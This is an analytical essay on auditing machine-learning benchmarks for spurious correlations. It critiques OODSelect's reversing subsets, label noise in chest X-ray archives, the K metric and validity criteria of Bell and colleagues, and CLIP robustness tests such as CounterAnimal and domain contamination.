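When there are only two labels, a model is marked wrong if it classifies a mislabeled image correctly, and right if it misclassifies it. Suppose three models classify 80%, 90% and 95% of images correctly, and the label errors are unrelated to the models' mistakes. On the mislabeled images, they will score 20%, 10% and 5%, so accuracy on those images falls as the models improve, even without a spurious feature. These label errors are in the test data, whereas the memorized errors that Sanyal and colleagues studied were in the training data. Kaplun and colleagues also warn that mislabeled images naturally show a negative trend.

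A fairly small number of label errors can be enough to produce a large subset where the trend reverses. If the search combines 1,000 mislabeled images with 4,000 that every model gets right, the three models score 84%, 82% and 81% on the 5,000.

Salaudeen and colleagues reply that their search doesn't confuse spurious correlations with general difficulty, such as label noise, because the most misclassified images have correlations near zero. Their appendix only partly supports this. For the 1,000 most misclassified chest X-rays, the correlation is exactly 0.00, probably because every model gets all of them wrong, so accuracy doesn't vary. For longer lists, it falls to −0.40 at 5,000 images and −0.44 at 7,500, then rises again. At hospital 5, the 500 most misclassified images have a correlation of −0.51. With 5,000 images from that hospital, the correlation is −0.44 for the most misclassified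 and −0.43 for those found by OODSelect, so the search did no better than simply picking the images that models most often get wrong.

Mislabeled images with a falling trend are also unlikely to be at the very top of such a list. If an image is so clear that every model classifies it correctly, a wrong label makes every model score zero on it, so there is no trend. The trend falls when a mislabeled image is somewhat hard to classify, because weak models sometimes misclassify it in a way that matches the wrong label. These images come further down the list, which is where the negative correlations appear for the chest X-rays.

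The reply is more convincing for the largest subsets. The 55,000 most misclassified chest X-rays have a correlation of 0.84, so difficulty alone can't explain a reversed trend in a subset of that size. But OODSelect can leave out difficult images with a rising trend and keep mislabeled ones with a falling trend, while ranking images by difficulty doesn't separate the two.

There is good reason to doubt the labels in this archive. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, explain that a rule-based program produced them from the text of radiologists' reports. They cite an evaluation in which the program's "No Finding" labels reached an F1 score of 54.3% against labels from radiologists. F1 combines the share of the program's "No Finding" labels that are right with the share of true "No Finding" cases that it catches. Two of the paper's authors,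 Haoran Zhang and Ghassemi, later worked on OODSelect, which used the same label from the same archive. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that two experts reviewed 120 cases from the archive, and that one disagreed with the labels in 58 cases and the other in 49. Those cases involved several diagnoses, so the figures aren't an error rate for "finding" versus "no finding", but they do suggest that the archive's labels are noisy.

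Wrong test labels can also hide a reversal instead of creating one. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 6% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. With corrected labels, an 18-layer network would overtake a 50-layer one if the images that had been mislabeled became just 6% more common, so the smaller network must do better on those images once the labels are right. One likely reason is that ImageNet's training labels contain similar errors, which the larger network has learned to reproduce. Label errors could hide a reversal in the chest X-rays too, because the same program labeled CheXpert, one of the four training archives.

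### Relabeling a sample

The correlations alone don't show which of these effects is larger. To find out, an auditor can have experts relabel some of the images. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues did a similar check, in which a radiologist reread 1,200 reports that the program had marked "No Finding". For a reversing subset, the sample should include both labels, and the experts should look at the images, not just the reports, where possible. They might relabel 300 images from the subset and 300 from the rest of the test set, in random order and without knowing which images came from the subset or how any model answered.

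A higher rate of label errors in the subset doesn't show that they cause the reversal. The search favors images on which better models disagree with the label, so it will collect label errors even if it also collects real failures. The auditor should therefore compute the trend on the same 300 images with both the original and the corrected labels. If accuracy on these images still falls as ID accuracy rises with the corrected labels, label errors can't fully explain the reversal.

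Whether 300 images are enough depends on how steep the fall is. Suppose the auditor compares the most accurate third of the models with the least accurate third on each image, and the difference has a standard deviation of 40 points across images. The average difference over 300 images then has a standard error of 2.3 points. A ten-point fall would be clear, but a two-point fall, like the one on the 750 images in the example, would need a much larger sample.

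Kaplun and colleagues used a filter that took less work when they built CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of 1,000 photographs on which the trend reverses. They began with a test set similar to CIFAR-10 and kept only the images that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly, assuming this would remove most wrong or doubtful labels. They then scored each image by how much accuracy on it fell as 18-layer networks improved, and took the 100 images with the largest drops from each of the ten classes. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on the new set fell by about 20 points. The trend also reversed for an architecture they hadn't used to select the images.

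Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain the whole reversal on those photographs. They could still explain it on medical images, where a general-purpose filter is less trustworthy. Such a filter also removes real failures that the filtering model shares. The trend turned positive again for networks pretrained on ImageNet, so whether a subset reverses the trend depends on the models tested as much as on the images.

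### From a list of images to a testable description

Linking the selected images to a spurious feature requires identifying what they have in common. The chest X-rays come with clinical and demographic records, so Salaudeen and colleagues used these to compare the subset with the full test set. Sex, race, support devices and "Pleural Other" all differed significantly. They conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, but they report only that these patients make up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full test set. A more direct test would be to compute the correlation for all patients with a pleural condition, whether or not they were selected.

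The 61% is puzzling because, if 38% of the films have no finding, almost every abnormal film would need to have this one condition. Perhaps the percentages cover only films whose reports mention the condition. It would be better to compare the selected films with the excluded ones, since a subset with 77% of the test set can't differ much from the whole. The difference in support devices, a label that includes tubes and wires, makes chest drains an obvious candidate to check.

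For the photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues tried to generate descriptions automatically. One model wrote captions, a language model proposed properties that were more common in the selected images, and a third model scored how well each property fitted the images. For Terra Incognita, this gave frost, motion blur, extreme weather and glare, which are at least plausible for camera traps. For VLCS, a collection of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, one of the descriptions was "x-ray or radiographic". The VLCS captioning prompt listed in the appendix is for describing a histopathology image, which may explain that result. Salaudeen and colleagues call the results inconsistent and note that the descriptions don't capture relations between features and labels.

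The comparison was also wrong for this purpose. According to the appendix, the models compared 200 selected images with 200 ID images, so the differences they found could include any property of the new environment, even one shared by the excluded OOD images. Comparing selected and excluded images with the same label would be better. Salaudeen and colleagues do this informally for Terra Incognita, where the excluded bobcats tend to be in the center of the frame in daylight, while the selected ones are partly hidden or photographed in infrared.

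An auditor can test a description such as "bobcats photographed in infrared" the same way as the result of a slice search. The auditor runs OODSelect on the first half of the test images, then looks for infrared bobcats by hand in the second half. All images from one patient or one camera burst should go into the same half, and the people labeling the images shouldn't see the models' predictions. The auditor then compares the trend on the matching images with the trend on random groups of the same size and label.

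For CIFAR-10, *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) generated captions for the kinds of images a model got wrong, then tested each caption by measuring accuracy on the images closest to it in a separate collection.

If the reversal doesn't appear in the second half, the description may be wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that networks can also use features that people can't see, such as those that let them predict a patient's race from an X-ray. In such cases, the auditor could train a classifier on the first half to recognize the selected images, then apply it to the second half. A reversal among the images it picks out would show that the subset has something in common, even if nobody can describe it.

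### What the search costs

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. The computing times they list total about 1,300 GPU-hours, or roughly six minutes per model, which seems too little to cover all the training. They released the selected subsets, so an auditor who accepts their training pools and labels doesn't need to repeat the work.

An auditor with a new dataset can start with fewer models. With 50 independent models, the correlation between ID accuracy and success on a single image has a standard error of about 0.14, compared with 0.03 for 1,000 models. A search with few models will therefore select many images on which the trend reverses only by chance. Most of that reversal will disappear on held-out models, so using too few models makes it easy to miss a real subset but rarely produces a false one. The held-out models don't protect against false subsets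 if they are near-copies of the models used in the search.

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend evaluating new methods on the subsets. Any such evaluation must also report the method's accuracy on the full test set. The search chose images on which less accurate models do better, so a method could improve its subset score just by being worse at the task.

Nobody seems to have independently replicated OODSelect or published a critique of it yet. Salaudeen and colleagues have toned down their main claim. They wrote in the preprint's abstract that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of pooling different kinds of examples, and changed this to "can be" in the conference version. The second wording is easier to defend while nobody has relabeled the subsets or tested them on new images.

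## Checking that the benchmark ranks methods meaningfully

Researchers mostly use spurious-correlation benchmarks to compare *mitigation methods*, training procedures meant to reduce reliance on the cue. A split can penalize reliance and still be a poor guide to choosing a method, because the method that scores best on it may do badly on other data with spurious correlations. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found an extreme case in published results, where the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in six contexts such as grass, rock and dim light.

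Yang and colleagues tested *deep feature reweighting* (DFR) on SubpopBench, the suite they built from twelve datasets. DFR keeps a trained network's features and refits only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. With group labels available, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds, against 69.1% for empirical risk minimization (ERM). On NICO++, it reached 23.7%, against 37.6% for ERM.

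The reversal is weaker evidence that the two benchmarks disagree than it looks. Across the 19 methods in those tables, scores on the two benchmarks correlate at −0.15 (95% interval −0.57 to 0.33), or at +0.18 without DFR. When Yang and colleagues hid the group labels, DFR balanced the classes instead of the groups and came first on both benchmarks, scoring 89.0% and 38.0%.

The number of groups probably explains this. NICO++ has 60 classes and six contexts, which makes 360 groups, and some have no training images. Balancing that many groups leaves very little data for refitting the last layer. Too little data would also explain why DFR's average accuracy on NICO++ was nine points below ERM's when DFR used the group labels.

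Worst-group accuracy on NICO++ is also a coarse measure. Four methods scored exactly 40.0% in all three training runs, and others scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% with group labels hidden. Such simple fractions suggest that the worst group contains only a few test images. If it has five, a single image changes the score by 20 points.

Bell and colleagues report similar disagreement between the datasets in WILDS, but the WILDS paper evaluated only four methods, according to Yang and colleagues. With four methods, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% interval from −0.96 to 0.96.

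### What Bell and colleagues require

Bell and colleagues define a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric for ranking methods, usually worst-group accuracy. The choice of metric can change the ranking. At the invented hospital B, the rule that uses both the lung and the drain has a higher average accuracy than the lung model. But it is wrong about all 25 films that show a drain and no collapsed lung, so its worst-group accuracy is zero, against 88% for the lung model. Relying on the drain therefore raises a method's rank under average accuracy and lowers it under worst-group accuracy.

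They set three requirements for a benchmark of this kind:

- *ERM failure* means that ordinary training leaves some groups with worse accuracy than others. They measure it by the standard deviation of an ERM model's accuracy across groups.
- *Discriminative power* means that different methods get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- *Convergent validity* means that the benchmark agrees with others that pose a similar problem and disagrees with those that don't.

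ERM has to fail on the benchmark, or a mitigation method has nothing to fix. But Salaudeen and colleagues note in their paper on misspecified benchmarks that ERM often has the highest OOD accuracy of any method on many popular benchmarks.

Convergent validity needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues propose a number, $K$, for how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

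$$K=\log\frac{P\big(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}\mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}},M_{\text{RW}}\big)}{P\big(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}\mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}},M_{\text{ERM}}\big)}.$$

Here $X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst test group. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network trained by ERM, and the denominator is the probability it gives to the correct labels in that group. $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same kind of network trained with a loss that weights each example with cue value $a$ and label $y$ by $N/N_{a,y}$, the training set size divided by the size of the example's group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land about 1.4, so the background no longer helps lower the loss.

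If the ERM network gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 and the reweighted one gives it 0.6, the log ratio is $\ln 3\approx1.10$. A $K$ near zero means reweighting made no difference, and a negative $K$ means it made predictions on the worst group worse. The formula doesn't divide by the number of images, but the published values make sense only as averages per image. A total of 1.32 over the 642 waterbirds on land would be a difference of 0.002 per image.

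$K$ does not depend on how common each group is in the test set. In Colored MNIST, for ideal predictors and a training pool where color agrees with the label 85% of the time, the average log-probability of the correct label on images with a misleading color is −1.52 with ERM and −0.56 with reweighting, so $K$ is 0.96. It stays at 0.96 whether color agrees with the label in 10% or 90% of the test images, because it is computed only on images with a misleading color. A high $K$ means that the training pool encourages harmful reliance, but an auditor still has to check whether average accuracy on a particular test set would show it.

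### Checks on altered images

Bell and colleagues tested $K$ by altering datasets in ways that should change it. One was Waterbirds. The other was CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which the task is to recognize blond hair and the cue is the person's gender as an annotator perceived it. (They also argue that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because this label could reinforce harmful views of gender.)

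| Change | Effect on $K$ |
|---|---|
| Stronger correlation between cue and label (Waterbirds, CelebA) | Rises |
| More noise in the background (Waterbirds) | Falls, if there was a correlation |
| Plain gray background (Waterbirds) | Falls |
| More noise on the bird (Waterbirds) | Rises |
| More errors in the background labels (Waterbirds) | Becomes less able to detect the correlation |

Mutual information depends only on the labels, so noise in the background or on the bird doesn't affect it. Replacing reweighting with group DRO gave nearly the same values of $K$ across all the datasets and alterations, with a correlation of 0.97. When the learning rate or batch size was changed, the correlation with the original values stayed above 0.9.

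So $K$ moves in the right direction, but a stronger correlation and a blurrier bird both raise it, so two datasets can have the same $K$ for different reasons. $K$ can also be low because reweighting failed, even when the cue is harmful. On MultiNLI, for instance, Yang and colleagues found that reweighting raised worst-group accuracy only from 66.8% to 68.8%, while group DRO raised it to 76.0%.

### Which benchmarks passed

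To measure convergent validity, Bell and colleagues correlated the methods' scores on each benchmark with their scores on every other benchmark. For each benchmark, they then fitted a line to these correlations against the difference in $K$ and reported the slope with its sign reversed. A value of 0.41 means that the correlation is typically 0.41 lower when the other benchmark's $K$ is one unit further away.

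The table includes two datasets they made themselves: Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and Animals vs. Plants, a control. In MetaShift, the task is to classify a photograph as a cat or a dog, with the indoor or outdoor scene as the cue.

| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure (SD over groups) | Discriminative power (SD over methods) | Convergent validity | Requirements met |
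|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | All |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 | All |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | All |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 | All |
| Civil Comments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 | All |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 | All |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 | All |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | None |
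| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | All but convergent validity |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | All but convergent validity |

ImageNetBG is SubpopBench's version of ImageNet-9. It has no background labels, so methods that need groups use the nine classes instead, and a low score for ERM failure only means that the classes are about equally hard. But the score of 0.65 looks too low. In Yang and colleagues' results, ERM averaged 88.4% on this benchmark and scored 81.0% on its worst class. With nine classes of equal size, that implies a standard deviation of at least 2.6 points. The verdict may well still hold after a correction, but it doesn't apply to Xiao and colleagues' paired background swaps, which measure reliance without group labels.

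Bell and colleagues give no pass marks, and for discriminative power the line is thin: MetaShift passes with 2.95 and ImageNetBG fails with 2.16. They acknowledge that outliers can affect a standard deviation, and here one outlier seems to decide the matter. In Yang and colleagues' tables for known groups, the standard deviation across methods is 2.9 on MetaShift and 1.6 on ImageNetBG. Leaving out LfF, a method that gives extra weight to examples a deliberately biased model gets wrong, makes both figures 1.5. **An auditor should therefore recompute discriminative power without the weakest method, and compare it with the variation between training runs of the same method.**

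The convergent validity scores also have problems. Waterbirds and Citybirds share the top score, but one is a near-copy of the other, so each is compared with a benchmark that has the same $K$ and should agree with it. MultiNLI's failure is also doubtful. Bell and colleagues warn against comparing a $K$ from BERT, which they used for text, with one from ResNet-50, which they used for images. But the table has only two text benchmarks, and one comparison is not enough to fit a slope, so the scores for MultiNLI and Civil Comments must include comparisons with image benchmarks. A better reason to set MultiNLI aside is that Yang and colleagues found its main problem to be rare cue values. Bell and colleagues add that its creators never intended it as a test of spurious correlations.

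### A control without a usable cue

Animals vs. Plants consists of photographs from Asia and Europe. Its group sizes match those of Waterbirds exactly, so region predicts the label as strongly as background does in Waterbirds. But it is hard to tell from a picture of a plant which continent it grew on. A linear classifier on the features of a pretrained ResNet-50 identified the region no better than chance, while a similar classifier did well at telling animals from plants. A network trained on these photographs should therefore have almost no spurious feature to rely on.

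ERM's accuracy still had a standard deviation of 6.47 points across the four groups, which Bell and colleagues count as ERM failure. But uneven accuracy across groups is poor evidence of a spurious correlation, because a rare class alone could produce this much variation. If accuracy were 97% on both groups of the common class and 84% on both groups of the rare one, the standard deviation would be 6.5 points.

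The control also casts doubt on MetaShift. MetaShift has almost the same discriminative power as the control, and its $K$ of 0.18 is slightly lower than the control's 0.22. It passes because of its convergent validity score of 0.15, which comes from a line fitted to a few points.

A control is more informative if it uses the same task as the benchmark. *SpurBreast* (2025) provides such a control for breast MRI scans. It contains one dataset in which the label correlates with the scanner's magnetic field strength, another in which it correlates with vertical alignment, and a baseline with neither correlation. If methods rank in the same order on the baseline as on one of the other datasets, that order probably has little to do with the correlation in that dataset.

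### Choosing a method from the closest benchmark

Someone with a new dataset could pick the method with the best average over all benchmarks. Bell and colleagues suggest instead either averaging only over the valid benchmarks, or computing $K$ for the new dataset and taking the best method from the valid benchmark with the closest $K$. They tried this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new, including Dollar Street, which contains photographs of household objects from different parts of the world.

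Group DRO performed best on average over all benchmarks, but ReSample, which draws equally from each group in training, did when only the valid ones were averaged. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| "New" dataset | Group DRO | ReSample | Closest benchmark | Its best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | CheXpert | 87.4 |
| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | Citybirds | 74.0 |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | Waterbirds | 88.5 |
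| Colored MNIST | 70.8 | 71.0 | Waterbirds | 71.1 |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | Colored MNIST | 72.3 |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | MetaShift | 35.6 |
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | Citybirds | 86.7 |
| Dollar Street | 58.7 | 58.8 | NICO++ | 59.3 |

The closest benchmark's best method came first on five of the eight datasets, counting a tie on NICO++, where the two approaches chose the same method. The margins are mostly small. Across the eight datasets, the closest benchmark's method scored 71.9% on average, slightly below the 72.3% for ReSample, the method chosen by averaging over valid benchmarks. Group DRO scored 71.5%. The closest benchmark's method beat group DRO on six of the eight datasets, and six or more wins would happen by chance about 14% of the time.

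With so few benchmarks, even the closest one can be very different from the target dataset. MetaShift's nearest neighbor is Colored MNIST, whose $K$ is 0.62 higher, and the method selected using Colored MNIST did nearly eight points worse than ReSample. A close match doesn't guarantee a good choice either. Citybirds and Waterbirds have the same $K$ and nearly the same construction, yet the best method on Waterbirds did worse than group DRO on Citybirds.

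The procedure needs group labels for the new dataset, and noisy labels weaken $K$. It also assumes that the new user has the same kind of network, which matters because a benchmark that separates methods clearly with one network may hardly separate them with another. In Yang and colleagues' results on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 39.6% to 82.7% depending on the architecture and pretraining. DFR beat ERM by 36 points with the weakest of those networks and by 5 points with the strongest.

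A user with no closely matching benchmark may be safer choosing a method that does reasonably well across benchmarks. In Bell and colleagues' experiments, ReSample, reweighting, group DRO and CRT (which retrains the last layer on balanced data) had high median accuracy and little variation between benchmarks.

### What later comparisons found

The doubtful benchmarks are still in use. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) includes ImageNetBG, MultiNLI and NICO++ among its nine datasets. That is reasonable for a method aimed at uneven groups in general, but doing better on those three is little evidence that the method relies less on a spurious feature. The paper's ERM baselines match Yang and colleagues' on eight datasets. On the ninth, Living17, which tests objects of unfamiliar subtypes, it reports 48.0% for ERM, while Yang and colleagues reported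 27.7%. That 20-point difference could easily exceed the gain from a new method.

Rankings can also change when the mix of cases within the minority group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) compared methods on ordinary test data and on versions with that mix altered. On ordinary CelebA, a competing method called PDE had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method. On the altered version, PDE's accuracy fell by about 34.7% and the paper's method was clearly ahead. That method was designed for such shifts, so its win isn't surprising, but PDE's fall shows that worst-group accuracy can depend heavily on the mix of cases within the group.

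In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) dispute the usual ranking more directly. Using scarce data and a very strong correlation, they compared group DRO and DFR with methods that use explanations of a network's decisions. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and the most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited training images that break the correlation. These results warrant caution because Bender was the first author of the 2023 paper on that method, and because the study applied group DRO to networks that were already biased, although researchers normally use it from the start of training.

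The way settings are chosen can affect any ranking in this literature. Yang and colleagues found that selecting models by accuracy on the worst *class*, without group labels, lowered worst-group accuracy by less than two points on average. Delzer and Bender kept the spurious correlation in the validation data, as it would be in practice, and found that selection became unreliable because so few minority examples were left. Rankings from benchmarks with balanced validation data, such as Waterbirds, may therefore not hold in practice.

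The kind of cue and the amount of training data also affect how well a benchmark separates methods. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* argues that the cues in Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST favor methods that use group information, while the shifts in DomainBed give such methods less to exploit. In its Colored MNIST experiment with 500 training examples, an adversarial method led ERM by 5.5 points, with IRM in between. With 2,000 examples, the order was the same, but the lead shrank to 1.5 points, with standard deviations of about a point, so the benchmark lost most of its power to distinguish the methods.

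A benchmark's ranking may also reflect general accuracy more than reliance on the cue. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) looked for this kind of problem in 56 benchmarks of AI capability and safety, and found that safety benchmarks often correlate more with capability benchmarks than with each other. For example, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests had a correlation of 0.50 with questions from the LSAT, a law school entrance exam.

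An auditor can check whether a benchmark ranks methods meaningfully by comparing their worst-group accuracy with their average accuracy. CelebA does well on this check because the two measures rank methods differently. In Yang and colleagues' results with known groups, the six methods with the highest average accuracy, between 94.5% and 95.4%, scored 58% to 64% in their worst group. The seven methods that scored above 87% in their worst group had average accuracies between 91.2% and 92.7%.

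## Auditing tests of pretrained models and trained agents

The checks described so far require examining the training pool, but for many pretrained models only the developer can do that. OpenAI, for example, kept the training data for its own version of CLIP, the image-and-text model, private. Researchers usually test such models *zero-shot*, which means the model gets no training on the benchmark. They give it a list of class names, and it picks the one that best fits each image.

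Without access to the training pool, an auditor can't tell which test data are in-distribution (ID) or whether the supposed spurious feature predicted the label in training. The auditor therefore can't fully check the benchmark's claim.

At the invented hospital A, a drain multiplies the odds of a collapsed lung by 8 and a positive reading of the lung multiplies them by 7.3, so the best predictor diagnoses a collapsed lung whenever a drain is present, even if the reading is negative. If the training set instead contains equal numbers of films from A, B and C, a drain multiplies the odds by only 5.1, and the best predictor follows the reading of the lung. The same test films from hospital C would penalize the first predictor for relying on drains, but the second does not rely on them.

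### Zero-shot accuracy on the reversing subsets

Salaudeen and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested vision-language models zero-shot on the subsets OODSelect had found. As ID accuracy rose, accuracy on the selected images fell among models trained on each benchmark's own pool but generally rose among the vision-language models. The weakest correlations they report are 0.62 on VLCS, 0.78 on PACS, 0.84 on Terra Incognita, 0.94 on the chest X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17.

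They warn against treating these figures as evidence of robustness. The vision-language models did not explicitly train on the ID data, so both sets of images may be new to them. But many of these datasets are public, so the models may instead have trained on both sets. In either case, "ID accuracy" does not measure how well a model learned the training pool, and the correlation only compares two test sets.

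On the two-class datasets, random guessing could also explain a rising line. Suppose that 40% of the ID films and 39% of the selected films have no finding, and that several models can't distinguish the two classes at all. Each model answers "no finding" on a random share $r$ of the films. Its accuracy is then $0.60-0.20r$ on the ID films and $0.61-0.22r$ on the selected films, so the models fall exactly on a rising line. An auditor should therefore give both labels equal weight when computing accuracy, and drop the models that score near 50%.

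If the remaining models are competent, a rising line is evidence that the subset does not consist mostly of label errors, because wrong labels would lower the scores of good zero-shot models too.

### Test images in a familiar style

Sketches and paintings are a common OOD test for models trained on photographs. CLIP does much better on them than models trained on ImageNet, but its training data may have included many drawings. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed training images that closely resembled those in six ImageNet test sets and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell most on ImageNet-Sketch, by 11.08% of its previous value, and by 5.99% on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions. Near-copies of the test images therefore explain only a little of CLIP's success.

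But removing copies of particular sketches leaves all the other sketches in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, call this *domain contamination*. To measure it, they labeled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M, a deduplicated collection of web images, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these and applied them to whole training sets. With a threshold chosen for 98% precision on validation images, the classifiers give a lower bound on the share of renditions.

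| Training set | Images | Renditions, strict threshold | Renditions, default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.40% | 1.18% |
| LAION-200M | 199.7 million | 7.90% | 13.86% |
| LAION-200M without close matches to test images | 187.5 million | 6.40% | 11.83% |

Even after the earlier paper's pruning, about 12 million renditions remained, compared with about 5,000 in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then assembled LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million natural images, and trained CLIP on it. This model did noticeably worse on renditions, and they concluded that much of CLIP's apparent OOD ability came from having seen the domain in training.

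The design is convincing because it changes the training data instead of guessing at them. LAION-Natural has less than a third as many images as LAION-200M, so a model trained on it should be compared with one trained on the same number of images of mixed styles. The classifier used to filter for natural images had a precision of 95% on held-out test images, so LAION-Natural may contain a few million images of other kinds. Any renditions among them would make the drop look smaller than it should.

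Contamination can also make a benchmark misspecified. Someone might use sketches to test whether a model relies on texture, which predicts the object in photographs. The millions of drawings in CLIP's training data weaken that relation, much as adding the 10% environment to Colored MNIST's training pool removes the advantage of relying on color. A good score on sketches then shows that CLIP can handle sketches, but not that it ignores a misleading cue.

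### CounterAnimal and its choice of backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that most robustness tests target the weaknesses of ImageNet models and could miss the cues that CLIP learned. They built the CounterAnimal dataset to find those cues. For each kind of animal, they downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They discarded unclear photographs and labeled the background of the rest as snow, grass, water and so on. They then ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each of these animals, they called the background with the highest accuracy "common" and the one with the lowest "uncommon".

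Accuracy on polar bears, for instance, was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass. The final dataset has 45 animals, with 7,174 photographs on common backgrounds and 5,926 on uncommon ones. The names "common" and "uncommon" are slightly misleading, because the model's accuracy determined the groups, not a count of backgrounds in its training data. Snow is surely the more common background for polar bears, but it is less obvious that web photographs show vultures against the sky much more often than in trees.

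These are some of the results for CLIP models.

| CLIP model | Training data | Common | Uncommon | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, used to choose the backgrounds | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

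Wang and colleagues found a drop for every CLIP model they tested. Larger models and models trained on cleaner data had smaller drops, while more data alone did not reliably reduce the drop. Part of the improvement comes from accuracy nearing its ceiling. Between the second and last rows, the drop shrinks by 61% when measured in percentage points, but only by 37% on the probit scale.

Models trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP models, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet models are more robust to these cues. **Choosing the backgrounds by one model family's errors biases the comparison against that family.** Suppose CLIP and an ImageNet model each lose 20 points of accuracy on 45 of 100 animals when the background changes, and nothing on the rest, but the two sets of 45 are unrelated. Both lose 9 points on average. If the benchmark keeps only the 45 animals on which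 CLIP loses accuracy, CLIP loses 20 points and the ImageNet model still loses about 9. Keeping the ImageNet model's 45 animals instead reverses the result.

Chance adds to the bias. The average group has about 146 photographs, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 4.1 points. If an animal has four backgrounds and none of them affects accuracy, the best and worst will still differ by about 8.5 points on average, which is enough to pass the 5% rule. This may be one reason the model used to choose the backgrounds has the largest drop. Chance in the selection can't explain the drops in the other models, which weren't used to choose the backgrounds.

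Wang and colleagues chose this bias deliberately to test CLIP's own weaknesses. They reply that the drops carry over to other CLIP models, and they leave out the selecting model's architecture and training data when they study scale. This is a good defense of the dataset as a test for CLIP models, but a fair comparison with ImageNet models would need a second set of backgrounds chosen in the same way with an ImageNet model. *From What to How* (2025) used a different collection of misleading images, including 50 dataset artifacts known from earlier work, and found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. The ranking may therefore depend on where the cues came from.

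### Whether the background causes the drop

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to separate errors caused by the background from errors with other causes, such as a flamingo's different appearance in flight or a vulture being partly hidden in a tree. They masked groups of similar image patches in turn, measured how far CLIP's match with its predicted class fell, and checked whether the influential regions lay on the animal or the background. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the common group and 46.6% of the uncommon group. The background accounted for 6.23% of the errors in the common group and 7.26% in the uncommon group, or 2.0% and 3.4% of all images in the respective groups. It therefore explains only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap.

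This probably understates the background's role. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. A model could attend mainly to the animal and still use the forest to decide between the two. If the forest is missing, the model misclassifies the jaguar while attending to it, and the method attributes the error to the foreground.

Removing the background is a more direct test. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) did this with OCCAM, a method that isolates the object before classifying it. The gaps of about 10% and 6% for two strong CLIP models hardly changed, so something besides the background must make the "uncommon" photographs harder, at least for these models.

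Agarwal and colleagues offer a more controlled benchmark, COVAR, for which an image-editing model placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background. CLIP's accuracy was 23.78 points lower on average than on unedited photographs. It barely changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Faulty edits could account for some of the drop, because the comparison lacks the same-class control that Xiao and colleagues used.

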